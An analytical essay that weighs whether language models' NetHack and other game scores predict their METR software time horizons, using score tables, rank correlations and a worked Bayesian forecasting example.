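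The search system that Ryan and colleagues described in November 2026 also depends on repeated attempts. Their company, Antithesis, makes a tool that tests software by exploring huge numbers of possible runs. AI agents write a partial description of how to play NetHack, and the search fills in the rest. It finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on those seeds.

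Finding a winning path is much easier than winning a game with one life. Suppose a clumsy player wins one game in 1,000. A search that tries 5,000 variations of that player's moves has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one win, without the player improving. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate an error rate per turn from Antithesis's 80 percent the way they could from a win rate in ordinary games.

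The method would be useful outside NetHack wherever a company can copy a situation and try again. Antithesis, for example, sells it for testing software. It would not help an agent deciding whether to pay an invoice, because the agent cannot make 5,000 payments and keep the one that turns out well. BotHack's rules about puddings have no use outside the game.

A language model can also help someone get a high score without good play. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (2026) describes how a version of GPT-5.6, asked in August 2026 to look for bugs in NetHack 5.0, found a way to crash the game on demand within a few hours. The writer used the crashes to duplicate items and reached the top of the leaderboard. The score reflected the model's ability to find security bugs, which matters outside the game, but not an ability to plan or survive.

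### Time horizons beside NetHack scores

The bots' scores do not settle whether NetHack is a good test for language models, just as a calculator's perfect score would not make an arithmetic exam useless for assessing pupils. NetHack's value for forecasting depends on whether, among language models without special training, the better players also have longer time horizons.

Few models have both a roguelike score and a METR time horizon. The horizons below use the revised method METR (2026) introduced in January, when it added tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, with a plausible range of about two to eight hours.

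| Model | Released | Time horizon | NetHack progression | How the NetHack figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 0.37% | standard test, average of 5 games |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 1.57% | standard test, average of 5 games |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 20 minutes | 0.58% | standard test, average of 5 games |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1.78% | primitive actions in the CodeHack study, average of 32 games |
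| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 12.56% | Glyphbox harness, best of 37 games |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | 11 hours 18 minutes | 13.5% | coding tools without a log, average best of 5 games in the same dungeon |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

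rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The first four models are the most comparable because they played with plain commands and their figures are averages. Only o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places between the two orderings, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.8. But with only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six, since four of the 24 possible orders do.

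The rank correlation across all six models is 0.94, which would rarely happen by chance. But the last two models had much better tools, and their figures are inflated because they are best scores. The six models also come in exactly the same order by release date as by time horizon, so release date predicts their NetHack scores just as well. These data therefore cannot separate general improvement from a specific link between games and autonomy.

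Comparing models released at about the same time would help, but the table contains only one such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview came out a month apart with almost identical horizons, but o1-preview's NetHack score was nearly three times as high. Each model played only five games, so one lucky game could account for the difference.

The size of the changes is more informative than their order. In the year between o1-preview and GPT-5, the time horizon of software agents grew elevenfold, from about 20 minutes to several hours, while the plain-command NetHack score went from 1.57 to 1.78 percent. Someone who watched only NetHack would have concluded that agents had barely improved. The two harnesses differed, and the CodeHack study stopped games after 5,000 steps, but those differences would have to hide a very large gain for the two measures to agree.

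NetHack scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra averaged at least 4.1 percent on the standard test, more than twice GPT-5's score. The test evidently could not separate models while nearly all of them died at the top of the dungeon, and it became more sensitive once they began to survive there.

There is better evidence that stronger models play better when the test setup allows it. In the CodeHack study, skills revealed differences between models that primitive actions had hidden. Cupiał and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models by cost per game, but that result may be partly circular because a game costs more when the character survives longer. In Fox and colleagues' tests without a log, GPT-5.6 also scored well above Kimi K3, though the two models ran in different agent frameworks.

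NetHack measures something that improves with general ability, but when models score close to zero with a plain harness, their scores are little help in telling which models are stronger and almost no help in estimating how long a software task they can finish.

### How far a 2 percent score should have moved a forecast

Suppose a forecaster learns in January 2026 that a leading model averages 2 percent on the standard NetHack test. The forecaster wants to know whether, by the end of the year, agents will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

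The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose a forecaster thinks language models are as likely as not to have real limits in planning and memory. The forecaster gives agents a 30 percent chance of managing day-long tasks that year if the limits exist and a 90 percent chance if they don't. Before seeing the score, the forecaster puts the overall chance at 60 percent, the average of the two.

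The score should change the forecast by changing the odds that the limits exist:

odds after the score = odds before × (chance of the score if limits exist) / (chance of the score if they do not).

Suppose a model with real limits would score 2 percent or less 95 percent of the time. The result then depends on how often a model without those limits would also score that badly:

| Chance of so low a score without real limits | How much likelier real limits make it | Chance that limits exist, after the score | Forecast for day-long tasks |
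|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 times | 51% | 59% |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 66% | 51% |
| 10% | 9.5 times | 90% | 36% |

Two forecasters can agree about the score, the rule and the starting odds of 60 percent and still end up 23 points apart, because they disagree about how much the clumsy interface lowers scores. One who thinks it would drag almost any model down to 2 percent should hardly change the forecast, while one who thinks a capable planner would do well despite it should cut the forecast to 36 percent.

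The later results help somewhat in choosing a row. GPT-6 Astra could win NetHack with its own tools. On the standard test it averaged at least 4.1 percent, and its average was not far above 2 percent if its other four games went badly. The interface clearly lowers scores a great deal, but a model able to win would probably score above 2 percent more than one time in ten. Something near the middle row seems most reasonable, which makes a 2 percent score modest evidence of a real weakness.

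The bigger mistake was probably the other assumption, that such a weakness in planning would cut the chance of day-long software tasks to 30 percent. Horizons had already grown elevenfold between two models that played NetHack about equally badly. Given that growth, a forecaster might have put the chance at 80 percent with the weakness and 90 percent without it. The starting forecast would then be 85 percent, and even the strongest evidence of poor planning in the table would lower it only to 81 percent.

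Forecasters can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose five models each score 2 percent, and the forecaster multiplies the odds that real limits exist by 1.9 for each one. Those odds would rise to about 25 to 1, and the forecast would fall from 60 to 32 percent. But all five models had the same 16-observation window and single-step commands. If the interface caused the first low score, it probably caused the other four, so those four add little evidence of real limits.

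Agents passed the eight-hour mark almost at once, in February 2026. The evidence against the 36 percent forecast is that software horizons had been growing for over a year without a matching rise in plain NetHack scores. The outcome alone does not prove the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 36 percent chance happen about one time in three.

### Forecasts that cited games

Several forecasts and claims from 2025 and 2026 rested partly on how badly models played. The clearest ones can now be compared with what happened:

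| Claim | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software horizons would level off before 8 hours (Wyeth) | 2025 | About 12 hours by February 2026 |
| A language model would win NetHack only with a meticulous hand-built harness (Kenny) | January 2026 | GPT-6 Astra built its own and won in September |
| Models did not get better at Earthborne Rangers with practice (Epoch AI) | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice by October |

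Epoch AI did not forecast that its result would last, and it was surpassed within three months. Kenny had ended the January post by wondering whether Kenny or a language model would win NetHack first, and a language model did so about eight months later.

Wyeth's reading of the Pokémon runs holds up better. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a game that takes people tens of hours, in May 2025, but Wyeth objected that the developer had adapted the supporting software during the run. METR's estimate of the same model's horizon, about 40 minutes, supports Wyeth's caution against taking the result as a sign that agents would soon work alone for days. Finishing Pokémon made the model look better at long software tasks than it was, while early deaths in NetHack later made other models look worse at them than they were.

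Part of the difference is that Pokémon, unlike NetHack, lets a player recover from defeat. Neither kind of game directly measures how long a task an agent can finish at work.

GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win and the Gemini agents' Minecraft win both fit Wyeth's later suspicion that poor play was temporary. Wyeth thought in late 2025 that agents were not very useful outside coding. That view now looks outdated in at least one field, because Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) refers to swarms of a thousand agents that had recently solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

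These cases are a small and skewed sample, because people tend to remember confident claims that failed. Scepticism about long games was sometimes right. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed at Minecraft. But the sceptical claims in the table all failed because they treated a weakness in the models or harnesses of the time as if it would last, and the weakness shrank within a year.

### Whether games predict open-ended work better

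People who still give weight to game scores have a good argument against relying on the software record, which is that automatic tests make software unusually easy to check, both for companies training models and for the agents themselves. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than a business plan. On this view, rising horizons mostly reflect progress on work with clear answers, and games might give a better forecast for other work.

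Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, support the first half of this reply. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. If so, a company may take years to hand over work that an agent could already do, and neither time horizons nor game scores would predict when it will do so.

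One of METR's experiments shows how hard it can be to judge work that has no clear test. In March, METR (2026) published a researcher's account of asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build text versions of two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The researcher had expected this to be far beyond AI systems. The model produced mostly playable games for about $20 and $6, and the researcher estimated that a person would need two to eight weeks to match either one.

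In July the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version more closely and found moderate problems that had not been obvious in two hours of play. The researcher generally felt that models often produce work that looks good at first and worse on inspection, and that first impressions of a person's work are more reliable. The task was to copy an existing game with well-documented rules, so someone judging an original design would have had less to compare it with.

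METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It reports similar exponential growth in the other fields but different horizons, a result that can be used to convert a gap in ability into a delay. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

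If horizons in some kind of open-ended work are a tenth as long as in software and both double every four months, that work is about 13 months behind. A hundredfold gap would put it a little over two years behind. If open-ended abilities grow more slowly, as the "growing chasm" implies, the delay would be longer and the gap would keep widening.

The second half of the reply, that games predict open-ended work better than software does, is much weaker. NetHack has public rules and a clear ending, which make it easier to check than most software. It resembles open-ended work mainly in the long middle of a game, when nobody tells the player whether the character is strong enough to go deeper. A consultant halfway through a report has a similar problem, but a failed report doesn't end with a signal as clear as the character's death.

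The early evidence doesn't favour NetHack as a predictor here either. GPT-6 Astra won the game in September, but two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on open-ended work. This evidence is limited to one winning game and compares two different versions of the model.

A game with a vaguer goal can resemble open-ended work more closely. Y Combinator put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents cut down almost every tree near their starting point within 90 seconds. They spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food and drawing up a ration ledger, written rules and a permit system. They sent one another about 5,900 messages, or roughly 39 per agent per hour.

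The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon sent about two messages per agent per hour. The two runs used different models and harnesses, and 50 agents have more to coordinate than four, so the goal can't explain the whole difference. But the dragon team could check whether the dragon was dead, while no event in the game would have shown the 50 agents whether their civilisation was thriving. An instruction to improve customer service is much more like the 50 agents' goal than the dragon team's.
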